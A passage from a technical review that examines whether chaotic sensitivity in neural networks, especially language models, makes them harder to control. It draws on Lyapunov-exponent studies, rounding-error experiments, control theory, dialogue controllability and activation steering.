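These comparisons assign one number to a whole network, but sensitivity also varies from input to input. Storm and colleagues found large finite-time Lyapunov exponents along the border between two classes of points. They also mapped the exponents of a network trained on MNIST, which had 16 layers of 20 units and an accuracy of about 99%. Images of the same digit formed clusters, with exponents that were small or negative in the middle and much larger around the edges. Test images with larger exponents were misclassified more often, and an ensemble of ten similar networks was less certain about them.

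The researchers then followed an attack that gradually turned a 9 into a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose as the image approached the border between the two classes, and fell again on the other side. A network can therefore be insensitive to small changes at an image but sensitive a short distance away. In such cases, dividing the margin by the slope at the image overestimates the distance to the border.

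In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) analysed a case where this error is easy to calculate. Two classes of points follow normal distributions with equal spread, and r is the signed distance from the flat boundary halfway between them. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, ideally gives a score of αr, where α depends on the distance between the classes and on their spread. Training with squared error on targets of −1 and 1 ideally gives tanh(αr/2). Both scores change sign at r = 0, so the two classifiers make the same decisions and are equally easy to fool.

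Their sensitivities look very different. The first score has the same slope everywhere, while the second has a sharp ridge at the boundary. With α = 8, consider a point at a distance of 1 from the boundary:

| Loss | Score | Slope at the point | Score divided by slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| squared error | 0.999 | 0.0054 | about 186 |

The estimate is exact for the first classifier but far off for the second. A safe estimate has to use the largest slope anywhere between the point and the boundary. For the second classifier that slope is 4, so the boundary is at least 0.25 away. Panahi and colleagues also proved that with three or more classes, sensitivity can have a local minimum at a boundary. A ridge of large exponents is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a classifier to be easy to fool.

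A ridge often just shows that a network has learned to separate two classes, because the network's output has to change by a fixed amount between neighbouring examples with different labels. Storm and colleagues found that, as they added layers, the total growth on the ridge levelled off once the network could make this change. The ridges faded in wider networks, which were still accurate. The researchers suggest that networks with and without ridges may differ in how vulnerable they are to attack, but they did not test this.

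Storm and colleagues trained networks of 8 layers with 50 units, starting them on either side of the edge of chaos or at the edge itself. After training, the exponents at different inputs were centred near zero in all three cases, with some positive and some negative. A network's starting phase may therefore be a poor predictor of how sensitive it is once trained, at least for small networks like these.

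*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) tests whether reducing the exponents improves robustness in neural ODEs, networks in which the state changes continuously instead of layer by layer. Penalizing large exponents during training made the networks more robust to adversarial inputs. This is evidence that large exponents contribute to vulnerability and don't merely correlate with it, but the tasks had only two input dimensions. In two dimensions, an aimed change moves a linear score only about 1.4 times as far as a typical random change of the same size, compared with 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, so the experiment leaves out most of what makes image classifiers easy to fool.

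## How sensitive trained language models are to small changes

Most of the tests of premise 2 so far used image classifiers or small networks. In a language model, researchers can follow a small change through the layers while the model computes one token, or through the text from one token to the next. These need separate measurements because each generation step ends with the choice of a token.

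### Growth through the layers

Farid measured how training changes sensitivity in two small language models, Pythia-70M, which has 6 blocks, and Pythia-160M, which has 12. The developers of the Pythia family published copies of the models saved at many points during training. Each block adds its results to the residual stream, the list of numbers passed from block to block for each token.

Farid estimated the logarithm of the largest singular value of each block's Jacobian, using 16-token texts. Subtracting the logarithm of the residual stream's growth gives the growth of a change relative to the signal. A second measure, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent of the whole stack, does not correct for the stream's growth.

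| Measure | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent per block | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment between blocks | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

After training, a typical block of Pythia-160M amplifies small changes in its most sensitive direction by a factor of about 8.8 relative to the signal, compared with 1.8 before training. The mean exponent per block was still rising when training ended. The exponent of the whole stack of blocks changed much less, and in Pythia-70M it settled within the first 3% of training.

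The two differ because the most stretched directions of successive blocks stop lining up. The alignment measure in the table is the logarithm of the growth through the whole stack divided by the sum of the logarithms for the separate blocks. It would be 1 if each block's most stretched direction came out along the direction that the next block stretches most. For Pythia-160M, these figures imply that the product of the separate maxima rose from about 30,000 to more than 10¹³ during training, while the worst-case growth through the whole stack rose from about 220 to about 1,050. Much of that worst-case growth is growth of the residual stream itself. Farid's rounded figures imply that the worst change grows by a factor of about 10 or less relative to the stream in both models, before and after training.

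Unlike the gain χ1, these exponents measure the worst case, so a positive value doesn't mean a model is in the chaotic phase. For example, a six-layer linear network with Gaussian weights exactly at the edge of chaos would have a whole-stack exponent of about 0.24. Farid's results also come from only two small models and eight prompts.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured something closer to average sensitivity by following small random changes to one token through a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. The changes grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last few. In the middle layers, the size of a change was proportional to its size at the start, so the changes did not stop growing merely because they had reached a maximum size. In most of the network, the fully connected layers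 on their own amplified changes, but normalisation and residual connections offset this. A second model, with 3.8 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

### Regions where small changes die out

Sensitivity also depends on where a model's activations are. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "very" replaced by "in". They replaced the last token's activations after the first layer with a blend of the two prompts' activations, shifted the blend from one prompt to the other in 50 steps, and measured how far the model's final activations moved. The output hardly changed near either end, in what they call stable regions, and jumped somewhere in between.

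They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models, the output changed almost steadily along the blend. The jump became sharper with training and with model size. Training thus concentrates sensitivity at the boundaries between regions, which resemble the ridges that Storm and colleagues found between classes of images. A blend usually crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of units switched sign along the way.

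Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later found flat regions in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. They rotated an activation towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. The models were more sensitive to directions that represent a concept, such as gender or wealth, than to mixtures of two such directions. The difference is modest, since their fit implies that if a model is equally sensitive to two concept directions, a change along an equal mixture must be about 5% larger to have the same effect as a change along either one alone. Sensitivity varies far more between individual directions. By one measure, it was about 70 times as high for the most responsive direction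 as for the least.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with artificial ones in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Activations from real text sat in separate basins, which are regions where later layers shrink differences between activations. Barriers, where later layers amplify those differences, separated the basins. Artificial activations with similar statistics mostly shared a single basin, so the barriers are specific to the kinds of activation that text produces. Finlayson and colleagues also argue that steering a model works by moving its activations from one basin to another.

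Some evidence also suggests that models damp a disturbance as it passes through the layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that when a vector was added to the residual stream, the component of the resulting change along that vector decayed exponentially over later layers. That alone doesn't show that the disturbance died out, because it could have turned in other directions. The disturbed stream also became more similar in direction to the original, but this would happen even if the disturbance stayed the same size while the stream grew.

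These results are compatible with Farid's large exponents because a language model, like an image classifier, can be robust to most small changes but fragile to a few. The tests of stable regions mostly move one token's activations in random directions or towards those of another prompt, while the largest singular value measures stretching in the most stretched direction across all tokens.

### Rounding errors and the word "chaos"

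Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each operation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different sum, and the order can vary between runs on a graphics processor. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied the effect of rounding in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They shifted the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, and measured the change in the final hidden state, from which the model calculates its scores for the next token. They found three regimes:

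- The smallest shifts disappear in rounding, and the output stays identical to the last digit.
- Somewhat larger shifts change the output, but the change is mostly rounding error and hardly depends on the direction of the shift.
- Still larger shifts have the effect that the Jacobian predicts.

Islam and colleagues call the middle regime chaotic because of its steep slopes. They measured these slopes by increasing the shift in tiny steps and dividing each change in the hidden state by the step size. Across two models and two sets of prompts, the mean slope ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million, while the median was zero. The slopes are huge because the steps are tiny. For example, a jump of 0.0001 over a step of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a slope of one million. The hidden state's largest drift over a whole series of steps was between about 0.0001 and 0.015. In three of the four cases, the top token's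 average lead over the runner-up stayed the same to four decimal places.

These slopes depend on the size of the step, whereas slopes that reflected the sensitivity of the model's function would settle at a fixed value as the steps shrank. Islam and colleagues also showed that averaging removes the excess. For one prompt, a single estimate of the growth along the most stretched direction was above 900, but averaging over 100 runs with tiny random noise gave about 600, close to the true singular value of 615.

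*Induced Numerical Instability* (Wong, Sun and Sinha, 2026) distinguishes rounding error, which comes from limited precision, from the sensitivity of the function itself, which greater precision cannot remove. Most of what Islam and colleagues call chaos is rounding error. They found the same regimes in 64-bit arithmetic, but at much smaller shifts.

Rounding can still change the text when two tokens nearly tie. Islam and colleagues adjusted an input until the top two scores were almost equal, then mapped which token scored higher on a grid of points 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The top token differed between neighbouring points about 16% of the time. The researchers constructed this near-tie, so the result doesn't indicate how often near-ties occur in ordinary text.

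### Ordinary text generation

According to Farid, no one had measured a Lyapunov exponent for ordinary text generation by November 2026. The concept is hard to apply because the difference between two runs is no longer small once their tokens differ.

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They made tiny random changes to the embeddings of a prompt and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model choose the most probable token at every step. In about 90% of the pairs of runs they compared, the tokens were the same for a while and then differed. The distance between the two runs' hidden states sometimes shrank while the tokens matched, then jumped when they differed.

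This is good evidence that a tiny change can eventually alter the text, but weak evidence of chaos. Exponential growth was generally a poor fit to the distances, and Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a robust Lyapunov exponent. They made changes of 0.00035 or 0.0004, close to the rounding step of about 0.0005 in their 16-bit arithmetic, so rounding may have contributed to the separation. They also tested only one model in this way.

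A simpler explanation for the pattern is that the altered prompt stays in the context and slightly shifts the scores for every later token. If 1 choice in 200 were close enough for this shift to change which token is chosen, the two runs would separate after about 200 tokens on average, even if the shift never grew. Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. When Jaca and colleagues restricted attention to a window of intermediate length, the altered prompt eventually fell outside the window, and runs that had written the same tokens until then never separated.

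Horváth (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, reports the opposite of chaos. Nine models each continued 1,000 prompts for 1,000 tokens. The distance between the hidden states of different texts first fell and then levelled off. To estimate an exponent, Horváth fitted the rule

next distance ≈ λ × current distance + ε

and subtracted ε as noise before calculating the growth rate. The average exponents for six of the models ranged from about −0.2 to −2.

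This method can give a negative exponent even when nothing converges. With typical values for one model, two unrelated texts might stay 0.70 apart indefinitely, with ε = 0.47. Subtracting ε leaves 0.23, so the exponent is ln(0.23/0.70), or about −1.1. Horváth warns that the estimator agrees with the fitted λ partly by construction and is not a rigorous Lyapunov exponent. The negative values therefore don't show that text generation is stable.

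Repetition is a clearer case of ordered behaviour. Farid had GPT-2 and Pythia-160M write 320 tokens from each of 40 prompts, always choosing the most probable token. In each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended up repeating the same words in a loop. The loops also became harder to break as they continued. In GPT-2, the smallest gap within a cycle between the repeated token's score and the next highest score rose from a median of 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth. A change in the scores large enough to end a loop in an early cycle would often have no effect in a later one.

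### A model that reads its own averaged output

True chaos becomes possible when a language model's output is fed back without first choosing a token. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies a loop in which a model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector. The loop averages all token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, and feeds the result back in place of the vector. This vector is the loop's state. Two states can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, and the state stays bounded because it is an average of embeddings.

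When a model uses the same embeddings for input and output, the derivative of one step is

(1/T) Σ_p J

Here J is the Jacobian from the vector to the final hidden state. Σ_p is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities, so it is large when the model gives substantial probability to tokens with very different embeddings. T is the temperature, which sets how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens.

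The formula explains why chaos appears at intermediate temperatures. Suppose only two tokens compete, and the first scores 1 higher than the second. If p is the first token's probability, the size of Σ_p/T is p(1 − p)/T times the squared distance between the two embeddings. At T = 1, p(1 − p)/T is about 0.20. It falls to about 0.0005 at T = 0.1, because the first token takes almost all the probability, and to 0.025 at T = 10, because of the division by T. In four long sweeps with nothing added to the model's activations, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9.

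Jones called a loop chaotic if its estimated Lyapunov exponent was positive and it did not settle into a repeating cycle. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models. Adding a fixed vector to the activations widened the chaotic range, and random vectors did this about as well as one that represented philosophical text. Chaos also appeared in a model with 70 billion parameters. Some of these loops may eventually settle. In one region of settings for a small model, 74% of sampled chaotic loops stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps.

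In the batch-layout test, this chaos amplified rounding errors. Graphics processors handle several requests together, and changing the grouping can change the order of additions, and so the rounding. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the grouping. By the last 500 of 1,500 steps, the most probable tokens differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. The chaotic runs separated at roughly the rate their Lyapunov exponents predicted. When Jones kept the shapes of the calculations fixed, the two runs were identical to the last digit.

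This is chaos in the strict sense, unlike the slopes of Islam and colleagues, because the growth comes from the loop's own function. Seeing the contrast clearly takes high numerical precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, almost all the loops separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones.

Jones states that this loop is not ordinary text generation. An ordinary model reads back whole tokens, and its context grows with every step. The loop also differs from looped models that pass their hidden state through the same block repeatedly, some of which are designed to settle at a fixed point.

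### Whether rounding differences change answers

Jones also tested how often the batch layout changes a model's final answer. One test used 256 school mathematics problems and Soft Thinking, a published method that feeds averaged embeddings back into the model as it reasons. Processing the problems in batches of 8 instead of 16 changed 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. With ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model always picked the most probable token, the same change altered 2.3%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this model solved only 22% to 30% of the problems with Soft Thinking and 89% with ordinary reasoning.

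Three models trained for reasoning were less consistent, and the change of layout altered 10% to 22% of their answers when they sampled ordinary tokens. All 132 changes occurred on problems where at least one of the two runs reached a length limit, and none occurred on the 477 problems where both runs finished within the limits. This suggests that the models often reach the same answer through differently worded reasoning, although problems that finish early may also be easier. With a longer limit, 17% of one model's answers still changed, so these results don't establish the rate for reasoning that runs to completion.

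Jones also checked whether chaos in the feedback loop predicts a model's accuracy in ordinary use, which bears on premise 1. On 4,000 multiplication problems, the model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts for which its loop was chaotic. After Jones adjusted for problem difficulty, the model was 0.15 points more accurate on those prompts, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In another test, adding a small vector to the activations switched the loop between chaotic and non-chaotic for 508 of 1,000 prompts, again with no clear effect on accuracy.

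## What it means to control a system that amplifies small changes

Premise 3 of the tradeoff argument is that sensitivity makes a network's behaviour harder to control. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes, separates four questions that the word "control" can cover:

- **Reach:** can any permitted inputs bring the system to the target?
- **Effort:** how large do those inputs have to be?
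- **Holding:** can a controller keep the system at the target despite disturbances?
- **Prediction:** can a controller tell in advance where an input will lead?

Amplification affects each of these differently, and a system with a single number as its state is enough to show how.

### Moving a system and disturbing it

Take the rule

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

where x is the state and u(t) is the input that the controller chooses at step t. With a = 0.5 the system contracts, with a = 1 it preserves differences, and with a = 1.5 it amplifies them. The amplifying system isn't chaotic, because nothing keeps its state within bounds, but small changes in a chaotic system grow in a similar way.

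Controllability in the strict sense concerns only whether an input can bring the system to a target state. All three systems are controllable, because the input u = 1 − a·x takes any state to 1 in a single step. *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (2015) therefore measures difficulty separately, as effort, the sum of the squared inputs.

Suppose the state starts at 0 and has to be 1 after five steps. The final state is

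x(5) = a⁴u(0) + a³u(1) + a²u(2) + a·u(3) + u(4)

and the cheapest plan makes each input proportional to the factor in front of it. With a = 1.5, the largest push comes first, at 0.11, and the system magnifies it. With a = 0.5, early pushes fade, so the plan leaves most of the work to a final push of 0.75. The least effort is

1 / (1 + a² + a⁴ + a⁶ + a⁸)

Now add an independent random disturbance with variance 1 at every step, and let nobody correct it. The disturbances enter the final state with the same factors as the inputs, so they give it a variance of 1 + a² + a⁴ + a⁶ + a⁸. One sum therefore determines both how cheaply a controller can move the system and how far noise will throw it:

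| Over five steps | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effort to go from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.022 |
| Least effort to go from 1 back to 0 | 0.0007 | 0.2 | 1.27 |
| Farthest state from 0 with inputs of size at most 1 | 1.94 | 5 | 13.2 |
| Variance from uncorrected disturbances | 1.33 | 5 | 45 |

The same formula gives the effort of returning to the origin, except that the inputs must also cancel what the starting state has grown or shrunk to. *Minimum energy control for complex networks* (2016) therefore defines leaving the origin and returning to it as separate tasks. Amplification makes it easier to leave the origin but harder to return.

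Limits on the inputs also affect the two systems differently, restricting how far a controller can push the contracting system and which states it can recover from in the amplifying one. If no input can exceed 1 in size, the contracting system never gets beyond 2, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2 again. The amplifying system can be pushed as far as one likes, but once its state is beyond 2, inputs of size 1 can't bring it back.

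An attacker who fools a classifier is also controlling it, with a wrong answer as the target. If a small, well-aimed change is enough to fool the classifier, then it takes very little effort to control. If premise 2 is true, the sensitivity of networks near chaos also lets a well-informed user move the output with little effort. Premises 2 and 3 can therefore both be true only if "control" in premise 3 refers to something other than effort, such as holding or predicting the output.

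### Systems with many dimensions

When the state is a list of numbers, the sum becomes a matrix called the controllability Gramian. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of states. According to *Centrality measures and the role of non-normality for network control energy reduction* (2018), the least effort needed to move one unit from 0 along an eigenvector is 1 divided by the corresponding eigenvalue. The link with noise still holds, because a weighted sum of the Gramian's diagonal entries gives the H₂ norm, a standard measure of how strongly a system responds to random disturbances (*On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, 2014).

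The effort now depends on the direction of the change. In the map that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, suppose each coordinate has its own input. Over five steps, moving one unit along the first axis takes an effort of 0.003, and moving one unit along the second takes 0.75, which is 256 times as much. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) describes the same large variation in larger networks. A single number for a network's sensitivity is therefore little help in predicting how hard a particular change of behaviour will be.

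Where the inputs act also matters. If the controller can push only the first coordinate, it cannot move the second, because the map never mixes them. In a connected network, pushing a few units can move all the others indirectly. But *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) proves a lower bound on the effort needed in the hardest direction, and describes a tradeoff between this effort and the number of units the controller acts on.

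### Feedback and the information it needs

The amplifying system has a variance of 45 when nobody intervenes. A controller who can measure the state exactly at every step can choose u(t) = −a·x(t). This cancels the effect of the past, so the next state consists only of the latest disturbance, and its variance is 1 whatever the value of a. Exact feedback thus removes the extra variance caused by amplification, but it requires larger inputs to do so. The inputs have a variance of a², which is 2.25 for the amplifying system and 0.25 for the contracting one.

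Real measurements are not exact. An error e in the measured state adds −a·e to the next state, so the amplifying system magnifies measurement errors even under the best feedback. Feedback may also have to pass through a channel that carries only a limited amount of information, and a result known as the data-rate theorem gives the minimum. For a system with one number as its state, feedback has to carry more than

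log₂ a bits per step

if a is above 1. For a = 1.5 that is about 0.58 bits.

The controller must receive information fast enough to offset the growth in its uncertainty about the state. If it knows only that the state lies in some interval, each step makes the interval 1.5 times as wide, while a message of R bits can narrow it by a factor of 2^R. One bit every two steps isn't enough, because the interval grows by a factor of 2.25 and the bit only halves it. Two bits every three steps are enough, because the interval grows by a factor of about 3.4 and the bits can shrink it by a factor of 4.

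Early versions of the theorem covered linear systems without noise. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, extended it to systems with random disturbances, and *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with other general versions. In a system with several dimensions, the minimum feedback rate is the sum of the logarithms of all the growth factors above 1, so shrinking directions add nothing. In the chaotic random networks of Sompolinsky and colleagues, the number of growing directions increases in proportion to network size. If this rule is a good guide to those networks, the feedback needed to stabilize one also increases in proportion to its size.

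Feedback beyond the minimum gives tighter control. Suppose each disturbance lies in a range of width 1. With one bit of feedback per step, the controller can keep the amplifying system within a range of width 4, and with two bits, within a range of width 1.6. The contracting system stays within a range of width 2 without any feedback. An amplifying system with enough feedback can therefore stay closer to its target than a contracting system with none.

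A controller that knows the factor a only roughly needs a higher data rate, and how much higher depends on how rough that knowledge is, according to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014). If every message has some chance of being misread, the state of an amplifying system will occasionally make very large excursions. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that for a large class of noisy channels, the probability of an excursion beyond a given size can at best fall as a power of that size, much more slowly than for a normal distribution.

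Neural networks are nonlinear, and the theorem holds only in part for nonlinear systems. The minimum rate needed to hold a nonlinear system at a resting point is the same as for its linear approximation there. But *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* stresses that holding a nonlinear system near a point, keeping it inside a region, and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems, while similar methods solve all three for linear systems.

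Amplification affects prediction most. If the controller knows the starting state to within 0.001 and receives no more measurements, the uncertainty after 20 steps is about 3.3 for a = 1.5 and about a billionth for a = 0.5. A controller with regular feedback only has to predict one step ahead, so control can be easy even when long-range prediction is impossible. Premise 3 is therefore true for a controller that must choose all its inputs in advance, and it weakens as the controller gets more frequent and more accurate measurements.

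### Controlling chaos with small nudges

Chaos can even help a controller. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to make a chaotic system repeat a cycle by changing one of its settings very slightly at each step. Their method relies on the fact that a chaotic system typically passes close to infinitely many cycles that it could follow forever if nothing disturbed it. These cycles are unstable, so the system soon drifts away from each one. The controller picks a cycle, waits until the system comes near it, and then applies small corrections to keep it there.

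For example, the logistic map, a standard example of chaos, sends x to 4x(1 − x) and keeps x between 0 and 1. Its simplest cycle is the point 3/4, which the map sends to itself. A small deviation d from 3/4 becomes about −2d at the next step, so the system leaves the point quickly. If the controller can add a nudge p to the result, the next deviation is about −2d + p, and choosing p = 2d cancels it.

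If nudges can be no larger than 0.01, this works only when x is within 0.005 of 3/4. From a random start, the system takes about 270 steps on average to get that close. Holding it there then takes almost no effort, because a first nudge of 0.01 leaves a deviation of about 0.0001, and the next nudge is only 0.0002. The method still works with random disturbances of up to about 0.005 per step. With a steeper map, the same nudges could only correct for smaller disturbances, so here too amplification makes the system harder to hold in place.

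In systems with more dimensions, the cycle usually attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. Ott and colleagues choose each nudge so that the next state falls on an attracting direction, from which the system approaches the cycle without further nudges. They tested this on the Hénon map, whose state is two numbers. The average wait grew roughly as predicted as they limited the nudges to smaller sizes. Their formula implies that nudges a tenth as large make the wait about 15 times as long. When they added noise, the state stayed near the chosen point most of the time but occasionally burst into chaotic motion, less often at the lower noise level.

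The controller doesn't need the system's equations but does need to know:

- where the chosen cycle is,
- in which directions small deviations from it grow and shrink, and how fast,
- how far the cycle moves when the setting changes.

All of this can come from a long recording of a single measured quantity. Later in 1990, experimenters applied the method to a physical system they had no model of, and switched the system between two cycles at will. Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues extended the method to systems with more dimensions in *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*. The review *The control of chaos* covers "targeting", which uses small changes to bring the system close to a chosen state instead of waiting for it to get there.

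Ott and colleagues considered chaos a great advantage where the method is practical. If a system has settled into one stable cycle, small changes to its settings alter that cycle only slightly, and a different behaviour requires large ones. A chaotic system has many cycles, and small changes can select any of them. This is a counterexample to premise 3 as a general claim.

It is a poor model for ordinary language models, however. The method selects among behaviours that the system already passes close to, and it relies on the system repeatedly returning to nearly the same state. During text generation, the state never returns to an earlier one, because the text only gets longer. The feedback loop that Jones studied, in which a model reads its own averaged output, has a bounded state and real chaos, so the method would be more natural to try there.

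### Dialogue as a control process

Applying these definitions to a generative model requires deciding what counts as the state, the input and the target. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) does this for dialogue. Each turn is one time step. The state is an opening text at first, and then the model's latest output. The input is the user's next message, although the definitions also allow other interventions, such as changes to the model's activations. A readout turns each output into a measurement, such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1.

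The reachable set of an opening text contains every measurement that some permitted sequence of inputs can produce after a given number of turns. The controllable set contains the measurements reachable from every opening text. A single unusual opening could leave this set empty, so Cheng and colleagues require a measurement to be reachable from only 90% of openings.

Nobody can calculate these sets for a real model, so the researchers estimate them by sampling. They divide the range of measurements into N bins and ignore any bin that a random input hits with a probability below p. The chance that m independent dialogues all miss one of the remaining bins is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

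m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and at least N dialogues. With 10 bins and p = δ = 0.05, this gives 104. When Cheng and colleagues checked the bound on one model by repeating the estimate 200 times, about 40 dialogues were enough. A similar bound gives the number of opening texts, which is about 60 at their settings. To have 95% confidence in the whole controllable set, the formulas require roughly 12,500 dialogues for a range of ten bins.

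The bound requires no assumptions about how the model works, not even that similar inputs give similar outputs, so it applies to both ordered and chaotic systems. But it depends on how the researchers choose the inputs. The chosen prompts rarely or never produce measurements outside the estimated set, but a better prompt might. In the formality test, Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input could produce even the extreme values.

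### What the prompts could reach

The language tests used three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Another model wrote the opening texts. The user then asked for an output with a randomly chosen property, such as a story that is 37% formal, and after each miss a fixed template stated the requested value and the value obtained. In one version, the first request also included five worked examples. These are the shares of the range that were controllable after five turns with examples:

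| Requested property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, from 0 to 1 | incomplete | 100% | 100% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Length of a string, 1 to 10 characters | at most 80% | at most 80% | 80% |
| Even or odd number | incomplete | 100% | incomplete |

Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable for formality. No model was best at every task, and success on one task didn't predict success on another. Qwen3-4B could reach every level of formality but only a small part of the range of word lengths. On the word-length task, it tended to produce stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog."

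Coverage measures how much of the output range a model can reach, so a model can have full coverage even when its outputs don't match what the user wants. In the clearest case, two image models from the same study, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced the whole range of colour saturations, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues call these models theoretically controllable in their appendix, while their main text says that saturation is not controllable. Both descriptions make sense because some request leads to each saturation value, but a user can't predict which one.

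Other image tasks showed partial control. When the prompt asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the number FLUX-s drew rose closely with the number requested, with a correlation above 0.9, but was typically off by 3.5. All the image models had trouble placing an object in a requested corner and tended to put it in the centre.

The dialogues also show how feedback can fail. Suppose a user points out an error e and the model moves its output by g times that error in the right direction. The new error is (1 − g)e. If g is 1, one correction is enough. If g is between 1 and 2, the model overshoots but gets closer each time, and if g is above 2, every correction makes the error larger. If g is near 0, the model hardly responds. Cheng and colleagues report strong overshoots in formality, even though the feedback included both the target and the current value. In another dialogue, Qwen3-4B had to write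 something 96.31% formal, and its first four replies scored 99.72, 99.64, 99.62 and 99.64. Those scores are within the study's tolerance of ten points, but a model this insensitive to corrections is hard to control.

In Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the formality range rose with size. Accuracy improved less, and without examples even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random outputs. Janiak and colleagues found that larger models jump more sharply between stable regions, so larger models seem to be both more sensitive locally and easier to control with prompts. This is evidence against premise 3, but it is weak because the two studies measured different things and larger models are also better at following instructions. Cheng and colleagues did not measure any model's sensitivity, and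 a direct test would have to compare models that differ in sensitivity but not in ability.

### Who can observe and correct what

A language model has several nested processes, and a controller can act on any of them. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, distinguish four levels. At the lowest, information moves between the tokens of a text. At the second, activations pass from layer to layer. At the third, the text grows token by token, and at the fourth, the finished output goes to a user or another system, which responds. One step at any level above the lowest requires a complete run of the levels below it. They also count retraining as feedback, the slowest kind, which acts on the weights.

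The levels differ in how much the controller can observe. Someone who runs the model can read and change the activations at every layer, while a user in a conversation can only send text and judge the reply. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider this outermost level the hardest to control, partly because the inner processes finish before the user can respond. Their example of what a user can reach comes from *GenCtrl*, so it is not independent evidence.

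A model may be bad at correcting itself during generation because of how it is trained. In standard training, it predicts each next token of a text that someone else wrote, so an error at one token never affects the text it reads next. In use, the model reads its own output, including its errors. An early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in training, where further mistakes are more likely. Errors can accumulate in this way without chaos, because each new one may come from unfamiliar input instead of the growth of a tiny difference. Control engineers know a similar problem, in which a model of a machine fits recordings made without feedback but is inaccurate once a controller uses it.

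Amo Alonso and Pavone review controllers that mostly work at a single level, and they note that nobody has yet combined controllers at all four levels. Correcting the activations changes the text the user sees, and the user's reply then changes the activations that the controller was trying to regulate. Controllers that act on activations still have the advantage that they can check and correct the model's state many times before it produces a single token.

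## Steering language models through their activations

Activation steering allows a fairly direct test of premise 3, that sensitivity makes a network's behaviour harder to control. Steering means adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations at some layer. The later layers then carry the change to the output. If premise 3 is right, steering should work worst where the later layers amplify the change most.

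### How a steering vector works and fails

The usual recipe starts with pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a cheerful and a gloomy reply to the same question. The model reads both sets, and the steering vector v is the average activation at a chosen layer on the first set minus the average on the second. During generation, the activations h at that layer are replaced by

h + αv

where α is the strength of the intervention.

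*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites two known failures of this method. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that steering vectors shift behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs, and Braun and colleagues (2025) found that steering works only within a narrow range of strengths, beyond which behaviour degrades.

A simple approximation shows how both can happen. Let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability of a token we want the model to produce. Steering at strength α changes it by about

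−sα + cα²/2

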